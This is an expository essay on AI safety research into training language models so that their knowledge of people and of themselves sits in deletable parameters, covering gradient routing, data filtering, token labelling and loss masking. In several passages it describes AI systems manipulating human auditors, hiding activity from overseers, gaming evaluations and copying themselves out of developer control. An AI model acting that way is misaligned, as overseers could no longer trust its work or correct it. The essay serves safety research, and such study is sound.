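# Localizing a language model's knowledge of humans and of itself in parameters that can be deleted

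## Why build a model that lacks knowledge of people and of itself

People wrote nearly all the text that large language models learn from, and much of it is about people. A model that learns chemistry or calculus from this text also learns how people argue, what persuades them and what they tend to overlook. It learns about AI systems too, because the same text discusses them at length. Some AI safety researchers would like to remove a model's knowledge of people and AI systems while keeping its knowledge of subjects like chemistry.

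The proposal is to train one model on an ordinary text corpus and, during training, to steer whatever it learns about people and about AI systems into a known part of the model. The next step is to delete that part and use the remainder, the *restricted variant*, for work in mathematics, chemistry or engineering. *Knowledge of humans* here ranges from explicit psychological theory to unspoken inferences about what a writer wants. *Self-knowledge* covers what the model has learned about AI systems in general, about being one, and about its own training, deployment and behaviour.

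Nobody appears to have published an experiment that localizes a language model's knowledge of humans or of itself in parameters that can be deleted. The published experiments remove knowledge of biology, medicine, virology or a second language, so extending their results to knowledge of people or of the model itself means arguing by analogy.

### The case against human models

The argument for such a system predates the method for building one. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave several reasons for caution about AI systems that model people. Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Many safety proposals at the time relied on human models because they had the system learn what people want from their behaviour, stated preferences or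 approval.

One worry is that human audits may miss flaws in an AI system's work. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a new city. The engineers first run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the engineers should now build the network depends on what the system knows. If it knows about transit and little else, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it also models the people who will judge the design, it can aim for their approval as well as the city's needs. The audit will not catch a design that wins approval without meeting those needs, because the audit is itself a human judgement.

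This is a point about conditional probability. Write G for "the design is good" and L for "the design looks good to the auditors". Bayes' rule gives

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)].

A system's knowledge of its auditors raises P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design passes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good and every good one passes. If one in ten bad designs also passes, a design that passes is good with probability 0.91. If eight in ten bad designs pass, that probability falls to 0.56. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that removing human models does not entirely solve the problem. Engineers who keep debugging a system until its designs look right also select for designs that fool them, though this selection pressure is weaker than pressure from the system's own optimisation.

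Their argument about manipulation starts from the likelihood of mistakes. Any first attempt at an advanced system will probably differ a little from what its builders intended, so they should want similar designs to be safe too. If the intended system has an accurate model of people, a similar design could use that model to manipulate them. Hiding an activity from overseers or spotting a loophole they will miss requires a good understanding of human psychology, and a system without any is further from being able to do either. The post also raises some more speculative concerns. A very detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts agents might come to contain agent-like parts. They think this second risk is only slightly higher with human models than without.

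A model that lacks knowledge of people and of itself has to take more steps to cause harm in certain ways, but it can still do so. Kumar and Garrabrant did not present the arguments as decisive.

The separate case for removing self-knowledge comes not from the post but from *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by two members of the team that developed gradient routing, the training method at the centre of the deletion proposal. They suggest removing a model's knowledge of how developers train and evaluate it. Without that knowledge, a model should be less able to game its evaluations or copy itself out of its developer's control. They would also like to remove the influence of training documents that predict that powerful AI systems will have bad goals, presumably because a model might take such a prediction as a description of itself.

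### Usefulness and oversight

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher (later at DeepMind), replied to Kumar and Garrabrant that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours an AI system could have, so that after k bits a fraction 2^(−k) of the set remains. Picking out useful behaviour in a complicated world takes many bits. A system that has collected them and interprets them correctly understands people very well, even if nobody set out to build a human model into it. Withholding those bits limits how useful the system can be. Shah thought that many supposed examples of safety without human models, such as penalties on a system's side effects, only seemed to avoid the problem, because they rule out some bad behaviour but don't specify the useful behaviour.

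He also doubted the strategy because, if human models make systems more useful, somebody will build systems that have them. Avoiding human models would take either strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead that it could accept worse performance.

Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this. They noted that a transit network is for people, so even describing the task involves information about them, and that an abstract puzzle still reveals something about whoever designed it. They also admitted that it is unclear how anyone would use an excellent theorem prover to make the future better.

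Limiting a model to technical subjects avoids some of these difficulties. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, described "STEM AI", a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it is not thinking about anything else. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people. He thought it could still be enormously valuable, since protein folding and nanotechnology need no theory of mind. But he saw a risk that a model that thinks only about technical problems might still create other models that think about more.

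His more serious complaint was that STEM AI, alone among the eleven proposals, cannot help with alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). Its safety comes from not reasoning about people, but aligning an AI system with people requires such reasoning. The world might then get powerful technology, and easier ways to build advanced AI, without getting better at making AI safe. This complaint applies less to a model with a removable part, because the developer still has the full model and could use it for alignment research under tighter control. However, keeping the full model also keeps every risk that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

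Two years after the original post, Shah and Garrabrant discussed the question again, and this time their main disagreement was about oversight. Human overseers can give a system feedback on its results alone, or also on how it reached them. Feedback on process is valuable for safety because without it a system may reach good answers by methods that nobody understands or would accept. But this feedback also contains a lot of information about the people who give it, so a developer who keeps human information out of a system may have to give up some of the best oversight available. Shah came to agree that process feedback has this side effect, but he still thought oversight was the far more promising approach.

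Garrabrant had changed his main reason for avoiding human models, and now cared most about which kinds of thinking an overseer can tell apart. He thought a couple of decades of work might make it possible to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a highly capable system models people to help them or to manipulate them. If he is right, the safest line to draw is between systems that model people and systems that don't. Shah was more optimistic about overseeing systems that model people, which explains much of their disagreement.

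Shah agreed that tasks in physics or engineering are safer to pursue than tasks in sales or marketing. He also thought STEM AI was the lower-risk option for systems somewhat smarter than people, because a system without a model of people would struggle to betray them successfully. But he thought it was the higher-risk option for vastly more capable systems, because a system with its own goals would have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

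### How a language model comes to know about people

Kumar and Garrabrant remarked that an AI system trained in a virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. Language models are trained on text written by people, and the way they learn from it explains both the problem and the proposed remedy.

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its training task is *next-token prediction*: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. In the *forward pass* the model processes a stretch of text and produces its probabilities. The *loss* then measures how poor they were. For a single token it is

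L = −log p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The *backward pass*, or backpropagation, works back through the same computation to find the *gradient*, which records for every parameter how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training then shifts each parameter θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

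θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats over billions or trillions of tokens.

Representing what the speakers want helps a model predict the next line of a negotiation or a family quarrel. Training updates favour whatever lowers the loss, so they can teach the model some psychology even though the procedure doesn't explicitly target it.

Most current language models are *transformers*, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, divided into several heads, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), made of many simple units, which processes each token position separately. Both parts add their output to a running list of numbers that passes up the stack. Because the outputs are added, a researcher can *ablate* some heads or MLP units by setting their parameters to zero, and the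 model will still run. It may run less well, since other parts may have come to depend on the ones removed.

### From the proposal to a method

Alex Turner connected the worry about human models to this method in *Gradient Routing*, a short October 2024 talk on research he had supervised (Turner, 2024). His example was a model trained to help with machine learning research, which also learns to model human psychology as a by-product of predicting the next token. He wanted the help without a system that thinks about how to game the people it works for.

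Turner objected to raising the model's loss whenever it correctly predicts text about psychology, because this can warp the model's internals. A penalty on particular data creates an incentive to keep the capability without showing it on that data, so the developer may mistake concealment for ignorance. He proposed letting the model learn the material but controlling where in the model the learning happens. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024), the paper behind the talk, does this by setting chosen gradients to zero, so that a given piece of text updates only chosen parameters, which the developer can later ablate.

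*Gradient Routing*, a post that accompanied the paper of the same name, describes a wider ambition to build systems such as a technical researcher that knows nothing of human society or psychology, and a personal assistant that operates computers without knowing how they work. It proposes a "principle of least capability", which means identifying the risky capabilities that each application or user requires and ablating the others. The phrase recalls the rule of least privilege in computer security, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. The post also calls for evidence that a model lacks the ablated capability, for instance from an attempt to train it back in. It says the whole programme is most likely to fail because imposing this structure on a network reduces performance too much to compete with ordinary training.

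*Selective modularity* comes closest to the full proposal. It describes a physics research assistant that is pretrained on something as broad as the whole internet but ends up ignorant of human society, cybersecurity, and its own implementation and situation. The paper considers the objection that a capable model would work out the missing facts when it needed them. It grants that the model might, but argues that having to do so would make the model less effective at causing harm and give its overseers more to observe. That reply is reasonable for a model that has to reason at length in readable text, but weaker for the very capable systems that worried Shah.

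Any such method has to beat a simpler one, *data filtering*, which removes the unwanted text before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology knowledge that could serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Their filter flags documents that contain two or more terms from a list, and a small classifier then decides which of those to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities in 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on the filtered text, and the models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text. They could still use the dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. For a compact technical subject, filtering may be all that a developer needs. Even the strictest version of the filter,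 which dropped every flagged document, removed only about 8% of the pretraining documents. A comparable search for text that reflects human psychology, however, would leave few documents. Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler's team similarly think that filtering could not remove knowledge of human society without discarding prohibitively large parts of the corpus.

Deleting the knowledge after training would avoid that sacrifice and address one of Shah's doubts. He expected general scientific reasoning to be far easier to learn from people than to discover from scratch, and a model that reads everything first does learn from people. Only experiments can show whether the proposal works. They would need to test whether training can put the knowledge of humans, or the self-knowledge, in one set of parameters, so that deleting them removes it, and whether the model keeps the reasoning it learned from people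 after losing what it learned about them.

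## Deciding which text is about humans or about the model

A developer who wants to steer knowledge of people into removable parameters first has to label the text that contains it. Data filtering, loss masking and gradient routing all start from such labels. The published experiments used subjects with fairly clear boundaries, and even those took work to define. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, wanted to keep language models from learning medicine, so they had to decide what counted as medicine. They included neurology, virology and medical genetics but excluded psychiatry, psychology, public health and childcare. They based these choices mostly on what the medical exams in their tests covered, and there is no comparable syllabus for knowledge of humans.

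### What the labels have to pick out

It helps to split knowledge of humans into three layers. The first, *explicit theory*, is what psychology and social science state outright, as in a textbook chapter on conformity or a marketing guide to pricing. Labelling this text is like labelling medical text, because both subjects have their own vocabulary and whole documents devoted to them.

*Observed behaviour* covers patterns in how people act that a reader picks up from stories, news and dialogue without anyone stating them. For example, people who feel insulted reply more sharply, and someone who owes money avoids the lender. A whole novel can show such patterns without using a single term from psychology, so a keyword list would be nearly useless for finding this kind of text.

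*Inference about the author* is working out what a writer knows, wants and will write next. A physics lecturer who writes "recall that" assumes that the students have seen the result before, and a model that represents this assumption will predict the next line better. Any text with an author can teach this kind of inference, whatever its subject, so labeling text by subject cannot isolate it.

The safety argument depends mainly on the second and third of these layers. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about a system that models the people who audit it. A model without explicit theory might never have seen the term "confirmation bias" but could still work out what an auditor hopes to see.

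Self-knowledge also comes in three kinds. Much of it starts as *text about AI in general*, such as news reports, research papers, science fiction and forum arguments. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that training corpora contain extensive discussion of AI systems, and that in their experiments this discussion contributed to misaligned behaviour in models trained on it. This is a reason to count such text as self-knowledge even when it never mentions the model being trained.

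*Statements in an AI's own voice* appear in chatbot transcripts that people post online and in the sample conversations that developers use to train assistants. A model trained on sentences like "I can't browse the internet" can learn to describe itself the same way.

The remaining kind is *facts about this particular model*: its name, its developer, how it was trained, which tests it will face and where it will run. A corpus collected before the model existed cannot name it, but can describe its predecessors and the tests its developer usually runs. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could filter out text on alignment and evaluation, including text about honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and about monitoring a model's written reasoning. This text covers a narrow topic with a distinctive vocabulary, and is probably the easiest part of self-knowledge to label.

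Text about AI that is also computer science is harder to label. A paper on how transformers learn is ordinary technical material, but it also describes how the model itself works. The right label depends on what the restricted variant is for. Turner's imagined assistant for machine learning research needs that paper, while the physics assistant in *Selective modularity* does not.

### Documents, tokens and text left unlabelled

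The simplest scheme gives each document one label. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used this scheme to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's automatic classifier scores each article against 64 topics, and the researchers kept only the topic with the highest score. An article on the history of vaccination is therefore labeled as either history, medicine or biology, even though it covers all three. The topics include biography and society, but not psychology or AI.

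Token labels classify each token separately, which matters because many documents mix subjects. In the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping whole documents therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the remaining pages. Short passages can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Observed behaviour is surely spread across more documents than medical text is.

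A developer doesn't have to label all the training text. Shilov and colleagues use a forget set and a retain set, both meant for text that the classifier is confident about, and leave uncertain text unlabelled. The model trains on unlabelled text in the normal way, and a developer would need to test whether the unwanted knowledge in it still ends up in the removable parameters. This suits a vaguely defined target because annotators can leave difficult cases unlabelled.

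In the Wikipedia experiment, however, the team used biology articles, with 3.7% of the tokens, as the forget set. They then drew 10% of the other text at random as the retain set, rather than searching for articles that were confidently free of biology, and left 90% unlabelled. A random draw is good enough there because most articles on other topics contain little biology. But web pages that aren't about psychology still contain a lot about people, so for knowledge of humans, someone would have to choose the retain set deliberately. That may well be harder than choosing the forget set.

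### Labelling tokens at scale

No team of annotators can mark billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford automated the job with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that researchers normally use to study what happens inside a language model. When a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, x, and the individual numbers rarely mean anything that a person could name. The autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild x from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few of them at a time:

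x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern on the current token, and b is a constant. The dictionary here held about 16,000 patterns, called *latents*. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token, and because only a few latents can be active at once, each tends to specialise. In the autoencoder that Rathi and Radford used, one latent responds to health information in general and another to pharmaceutical research data.

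Rathi and Radford took a ready-made autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. One language model wrote a short description of each latent, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded descriptions that fitted their latents poorly, 600 medical latents remained. A token counts as medical if at least two of these are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their average. Requiring two guards against broad latents that also respond to ordinary biochemistry. A token next to a medical one also becomes medical if any medical latent is active on it at all, and this step repeats until nothing changes. This labels the whole of "insert the catheter" as medical, rather than only the last word. They chose these settings mostly by inspecting the results.

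Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire training corpus would take too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a far less compute-intensive classifier on those labels. The training sample had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from a pool of 128,000 documents. The classifier needs the context on both sides of a word, because "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security and the words that show which may come later. It therefore combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum of the two models' internal activations, produces the label.

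The same procedure could probably be used for explicit theory with few changes. For observed behaviour, a large autoencoder may well have latents for apologies, anger or reported speech, but somebody would have to decide which of thousands of latents count, and a great many would be plausible candidates. Inference about the author might not correspond to any separable set of latents. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders for small models may lack the right latents in harder domains.

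As a fallback, they had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and trained the classifier on those labels. For medicine, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. But this method relies on the contrast between text with the target and text without it, so the classifier has little to learn from if nearly every document is labeled "people".

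The text that expresses knowledge is also not always the text that teaches it. The classifier picks out tokens that contain medical knowledge, whereas the developer wants the tokens that make a model better at medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the difference, and judge from their results that in medicine the tokens that contain knowledge are a good proxy for the tokens that teach it. The proxy is much worse for knowledge of humans, since dialogue can teach a model about jealousy without ever mentioning it. Rathi and Radford suggest that later work could select text by its measured influence on a capability. For knowledge of humans, that would require a good test of how well a model understands people, and whoever wrote the test would still have to define what counts as understanding them.

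### How accurate the labels are

*Precision* (P) is the share of flagged items that belong to the target, and *recall* (R) is the share of the target that gets flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). On a test set of web pages, Rathi and Radford's best token classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, and their document classifier had 0.941. The first score measures agreement with labels from the autoencoder and the second with labels from a language model, so the two aren't directly comparable, and neither measures agreement with a doctor.

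Shilov and colleagues cite the hazardous-biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues as a classifier with 44% precision at 98% recall. O'Brien and colleagues report those numbers for the filter's list of 6,178 keywords alone, not for the trained classifier that reviews what the list flags.

The keyword list's precision on ordinary web text seems to be far lower than 44%. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model judge about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and the counts in their paper imply that only about 11% were relevant. The 44% comes from a test set that mixed scientific papers, and rewritten versions of them, with web pages that the list had already flagged, so every harmless web page in the set was bound to count as a false alarm. Without the web pages, precision was 58%. The 98% recall mostly reflects performance on scientific papers, because a relevant web page that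 the list had missed could not have entered the test.

In biology a developer can afford such errors. If that 11% is representative, relevant documents make up about 1% of the corpus, and a developer can throw away the 8% that the list flags to catch them. The arithmetic changes when the target is most of the corpus. Let π be the share of documents that belong to the target, r the recall, and f the share of harmless documents that the filter flags by mistake. Among the documents that pass as clean, the share that actually belong to the target is

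π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose a filter catches 98% of target documents (r = 0.98) and wrongly flags 8% of the rest (f = 0.08). If 1% of the corpus is target text (π = 0.01), 91% of the corpus passes as clean, and about 0.02% of what passes is target text. If the target is text that reflects human behaviour, and we use an invented figure of π = 0.8, only a fifth of the corpus passes and 8% of it is target text. Error rates that work well for pathogens would therefore give a small and fairly contaminated retain set for people.

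### Two sentences with three sets of labels

A chemistry paper might contain the words "We heated the mixture to 80 °C overnight. Surprisingly, no precipitate formed." A novel might contain "Anna set the kettle on the stove and did not ask where he had been." For simplicity, we count each word, number, unit and punctuation mark as one token, so the chemistry has 15 tokens and the fiction has 16. The table shows how three annotators might label these tokens. The first looks only for explicit theory, the second also includes observed behaviour, and the third also includes inference about the author.

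| Tokens | Explicit theory only | With observed behaviour | With inference about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | retain | disputed | forget |
| heated the mixture to | retain | retain | retain |
| 80 °C | retain | retain | disputed |
| overnight | retain | disputed | forget |
| . | retain | retain | retain |
| Surprisingly , | retain | forget | forget |
| no | retain | retain | forget |
| precipitate formed . | retain | retain | retain |
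| Anna | retain | forget | forget |
| set the kettle on the stove | retain | disputed | disputed |
| and did not ask | retain | forget | forget |
| where he had been . | retain | forget | forget |

The annotator who looks only for explicit theory marks no tokens, even in the novel. Counting observed behaviour as well puts 12 of the 31 tokens in the forget set and leaves 8 in dispute. Also counting inference about the author raises the forget set to 15 tokens, again with 8 disputed.

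Better instructions would not settle these disputes, because the same words can carry knowledge of humans and of other things. "Overnight" is a reaction time, but chemists often choose it because they go home in the evening, so it also reflects laboratory life. "No" reports a chemical result, but it becomes more likely after "Surprisingly" because the reader infers that the chemists had expected a precipitate. A restricted variant should probably keep the harmless knowledge that kettles go on stoves, but in the kettle sentence Anna is also busying herself to avoid a conversation. The same six tokens carry both facts, so a label can only keep or remove them together.

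People would also disagree about which text counts as being about the model. "As a language model, I cannot open links" is easy to classify, but an encyclopedia article that a chatbot wrote and somebody posted without saying so is hard. The article makes no claim about AI, yet a model might still learn from it how AI systems write.

### Looking for text without people

Annotators might agree more readily on which text contains nothing about people. Proofs, code and data tables are the natural candidates, but all of them retain some human traces. A proof that says "it is easy to see" includes a judgement about the reader. Code has comments and variable names written for colleagues, and a login page has rules based on what users forget. Census data based on self-reported ages often show too many people at ages ending in 0 and 5. Sensor logs, compiler output and computed tables of logarithms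 have fewer of these traces, although a person still decided what to record.

Traces like these are probably too slight to teach a model much about persuasion, and the retain set doesn't need to be perfectly pure. A more serious problem is that proofs, code and tables are unrepresentative. Shilov and colleagues use the retain set to train the model to work without its removable parameters, and their random retain set resembled the rest of their non-biology text. With a retain set of proofs, code and tables, the model would get this training only on text quite unlike the English prose in which a chemist would ask it a question.

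In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified a corpus of 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format, with 24 categories for each. A large language model labelled samples, the team revised the categories where the model's labels were uncertain, and small classifiers then labelled the whole corpus. Topic and format were nearly independent. A page on science may be an academic paper or a forum argument, so topic alone is a poor guide to how much human behaviour a page shows.

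Adding up topic shares would therefore give a poor estimate of how much text concerns people. Even mathematics, the most obviously impersonal subject, has no share of its own because it is counted under science and technology. Combining topic with format is more promising. For instance, software documentation is a better candidate for the retain set than software discussion. A developer could also reuse Wettig and colleagues' procedure with new categories, such as "shows people interacting" or "describes an AI system". Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because their labelling model could not reliably separate them, but a developer trying to separate text about people from all other text could not merge the two when they were hard to tell apart.

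Text about AI is presumably a much smaller share of the web than text about people, and much of it is easy to find by searching for words like "chatbot" and "neural network". Like text about hazardous biology, it is therefore easier to pick out with a keyword list than text about human behaviour is. It is harder to establish how much of the web AI systems have written, because a page written by a chatbot need not contain any of those words.

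## Masking the training loss on selected tokens

The simplest use for token labels is *loss masking*, in which the model reads the flagged tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the masked loss is

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 if token t carries a flag and 1 otherwise. Setting every mₜ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. A term multiplied by zero has no gradient, so training never adjusts a parameter to make a flagged token more likely in its place. But the flagged token is still among the earlier tokens in every later term of the sum.

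Developers already mask the loss this way when they fine-tune a model on questions and answers and want it to learn only the answers. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which gives each unwanted token a default label, often −100, that excludes it from the gradient computation.

### One sentence, token by token

Suppose medicine is the unwanted subject and a classifier flags one word, "insulin", in "He took insulin before lunch." The table shows the model's prediction for each word after the first, with invented probabilities.

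| Earlier tokens | Token to predict | p | Ordinary loss | Masked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | took | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| He took | insulin | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0 |
| He took insulin | before | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| He took insulin before | lunch | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The ordinary loss is 13.12, and nearly half of it comes from "insulin", so ordinary training would make that word more likely after "He took". Masking removes this term and leaves a loss of 6.91. "Insulin" stays in the context when the model predicts "before" and "lunch". People often inject insulin before meals, and a model that has learned this will predict both words better. Gradients from those two losses flow back through the model's internal representation of "insulin", so training still changes how the model processes the word, even though it never rewards the model for producing it.

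*Removal*, a stricter version, masks the loss on the flagged token and also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model reads "He took ___ before lunch". From the last two words, the model can now learn only that people take something before lunch. Rathi and Radford tested both versions. They note that masking keeps the context coherent but may let the model build useful representations of the flagged tokens, while removal hides those tokens completely but leaves gaps in the text.

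### What happened when medicine was the target

The most thorough test of either version is Rathi and Radford's medical experiment. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that the models were supposed to keep. The researchers measured the effect by computing the models' loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from unrelated fields.

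They first compared token filtering with dropping whole documents. Using models of 521 million parameters, they varied the strictness of each classifier so that it filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same rise in loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to the models' performance on biology.

To compare models of different sizes, Rathi and Radford measured how much compute an unfiltered baseline needs to reach the same medical loss as a filtered model. The *compute ratio* is this compute, C_b, divided by the compute spent on the filtered model, C_f, and the slowdown is its inverse. For the largest models, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 (a compute ratio of 0.033) and token removal gave one of more than 7,000 (about 0.00014). Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford show the slowdown for masking on a graph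 but don't state a number.

The slowdown ratio is useful for comparing methods, but it makes modest differences in loss look enormous, because loss falls slowly as compute rises, roughly as C^(−α) for some small α. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model knows a seven-thousandth as much medicine. If α were 0.05, that slowdown would correspond to a loss 56% higher than the baseline's, and a 30-fold slowdown to one 19% higher.

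Rathi and Radford point out that loss is also a slightly unfair measure here, because masking acts on it directly. A model could predict medical words badly and still have some medical knowledge in another form, so they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on other subjects.

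In a second test, the models wrote free answers to health questions that people commonly search for, and another language model graded them. The paper is inconsistent about how much token filtering lowered the grades. According to the main text, answers were correct ten times less often and were four times less relevant and coherent, but a figure caption gives factors of up to twenty for correctness and three for relevance and coherence. Answers to everyday, non-medical requests were nearly as good as before.

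In the printed samples, when asked how adults get botulism, the masked model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Psychology was outside the forget set, and the model seems to have used its knowledge of teenagers in place of the missing medical knowledge. The model trained with removal gave a looping answer about cell division.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran token removal again as a comparison for a different method, using the same text collection and models of up to about a billion parameters. At the largest size, removing 20% of tokens raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, against 1.27 for removing documents that made up 20% of tokens. But the loss on biology answers also rose more, by 1.01 against 0.44, so the ratio of medical to biology damage was about three to one under either method. This suggests that the advantage of token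 removal over document removal depends on the classifier and on how the comparison is set up. It doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the two at equal medical loss.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can make up for a weak classifier by flagging far more text than necessary and training a larger model on what remains, but in their experiments masking more text reduced performance on every subject.

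### Where masking and removal come apart

If masked tokens still teach a model something, a masked model should be easier to retrain in the unwanted subject than one that never saw the tokens. Rathi and Radford found this when they fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered baseline. The model trained with the tokens removed needed roughly four times as many fine-tuning tokens as the masked model, which needed about twice as many as the model trained on filtered documents. After refusal training, the masked model declined health questions slightly less often than the baseline, and the removal model declined them about twice as often as the baseline.

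The sample answers are less clear. The masked model still connected lung cancer with smoking, while the removal model recommended regular lung cleaning. The removal model did better on blood clots in arteries, because it at least mentioned poor blood flow, whereas the masked model described an infection of the heart and liver. Five questions are too few to rank the two methods.

### Why masked text still teaches

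Whether masking would work on knowledge of humans depends on what a model can learn from tokens that it reads but never has to predict. For example, an annotator might flag "lied" and "afraid" in "She lied because she was afraid" because they describe deception and a motive. During training, the model would then read both words but never have to predict them.

1. The model reads "She" and gets no signal for predicting "lied".
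2. It reads "She lied" and has to predict "because". A lie calls for an explanation more than, say, "She slept" does, so a model that represents this will give "because" a higher probability.
3. It predicts "she" and then "was", both unflagged. Some sense of why people lie helps here as well, since the reason could also lie in someone else's behaviour.
4. It gets no signal for predicting "afraid", so this sentence doesn't train it to name fear as a motive for lying.

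If the story continues "When her father came in, she looked at the floor", an annotator might well flag nothing, because the sentence only describes movements. But a model that connects lying and fear with avoiding someone's eyes can predict "looked at the floor" more easily. The gradient from "floor" passes back through "lied" and "afraid" and strengthens that connection.

More generally, let x be a flagged token and y a later, unflagged one. Masking stops the model from learning p(x | everything before x), but still trains p(y | everything before y, including x). When x is a state of mind and y is what the person does next, masking stops the model from learning to name the feeling, but the model still learns to predict behaviour from it. The ability to predict behaviour is the worrying one. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, a system trying to get its design approved has to predict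 what an auditor who is anxious about costs will let through, and it can do that without producing the sentence "the auditor is anxious about costs".

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes inserting an invented word throughout a training corpus and masking the loss wherever that word is the target, so that the model learns to respond to the word but isn't trained to write it.

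A developer could respond by flagging the behaviour as well as the feelings. But understanding the behaviour would then help the model predict the tokens after it, so those would need flags too. Masking everything to the end of the document would stop the leak, but the model would learn nothing from the document, just as if the developer had deleted it. Removing the flagged words would hide them, but "She ___ because she was ___" still shows that somebody did something for a reason, and the unflagged sentence about her father remains. Masking also discards much of the training signal long before every token is flagged. In the chemistry and fiction sentences of the previous section, the strictest annotator flagged 15 of 31 tokens, so masking them would lose about half the signal.

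### Training a model to understand text without producing it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to exploit what is a defect here. They wanted a model that recognises toxic language but doesn't write it, which would be useful for moderating online discussion. They started with OLMo 1B, an open model whose training data had been heavily filtered for toxicity. They repeated the last four billion tokens of its training, replacing some documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that the filter had rejected. A classifier scored every sentence, and the team masked the loss on about 115 million tokens in sentences that were definitely or possibly toxic.

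The researchers measured production by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results for toxicity. They measured understanding by training a linear probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. The masked model wrote much less toxic text than a model trained on the same posts in the ordinary way, and the probe worked better on the masked model.

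In one control, the team trained a model only on the non-toxic Reddit sentences, without the toxic ones around them. It gained no understanding of toxicity. Neither this model nor the masked one was ever rewarded for predicting a toxic sentence, so the masked model's advantage came from having toxic sentences in its context. That advantage grew as the team added more toxic text.

In a second experiment with facts, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo on biographies of invented authors and masked the loss only on the authors' names. They then asked the model questions such as what a given author is best known for.

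| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None on the biographies | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |

The untrained model often repeated the name in the question, which explains its first figure. The masked model almost never wrote a name and began its answers with "she" or "he" instead. It still gave fully correct answers about three-quarters as often as the model trained normally, so it had learned what follows from each name without learning to write the name.

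The team also tried penalising the flagged tokens, using a loss that rises as the model gives them more probability. This suppressed the names further, to 1.5%, but 22.3% of answers were still fully correct, so some knowledge survived the penalty. In the toxicity experiment, the penalty also made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. These results fit fairly well with Turner's worry that penalties hide a capability instead of preventing it.

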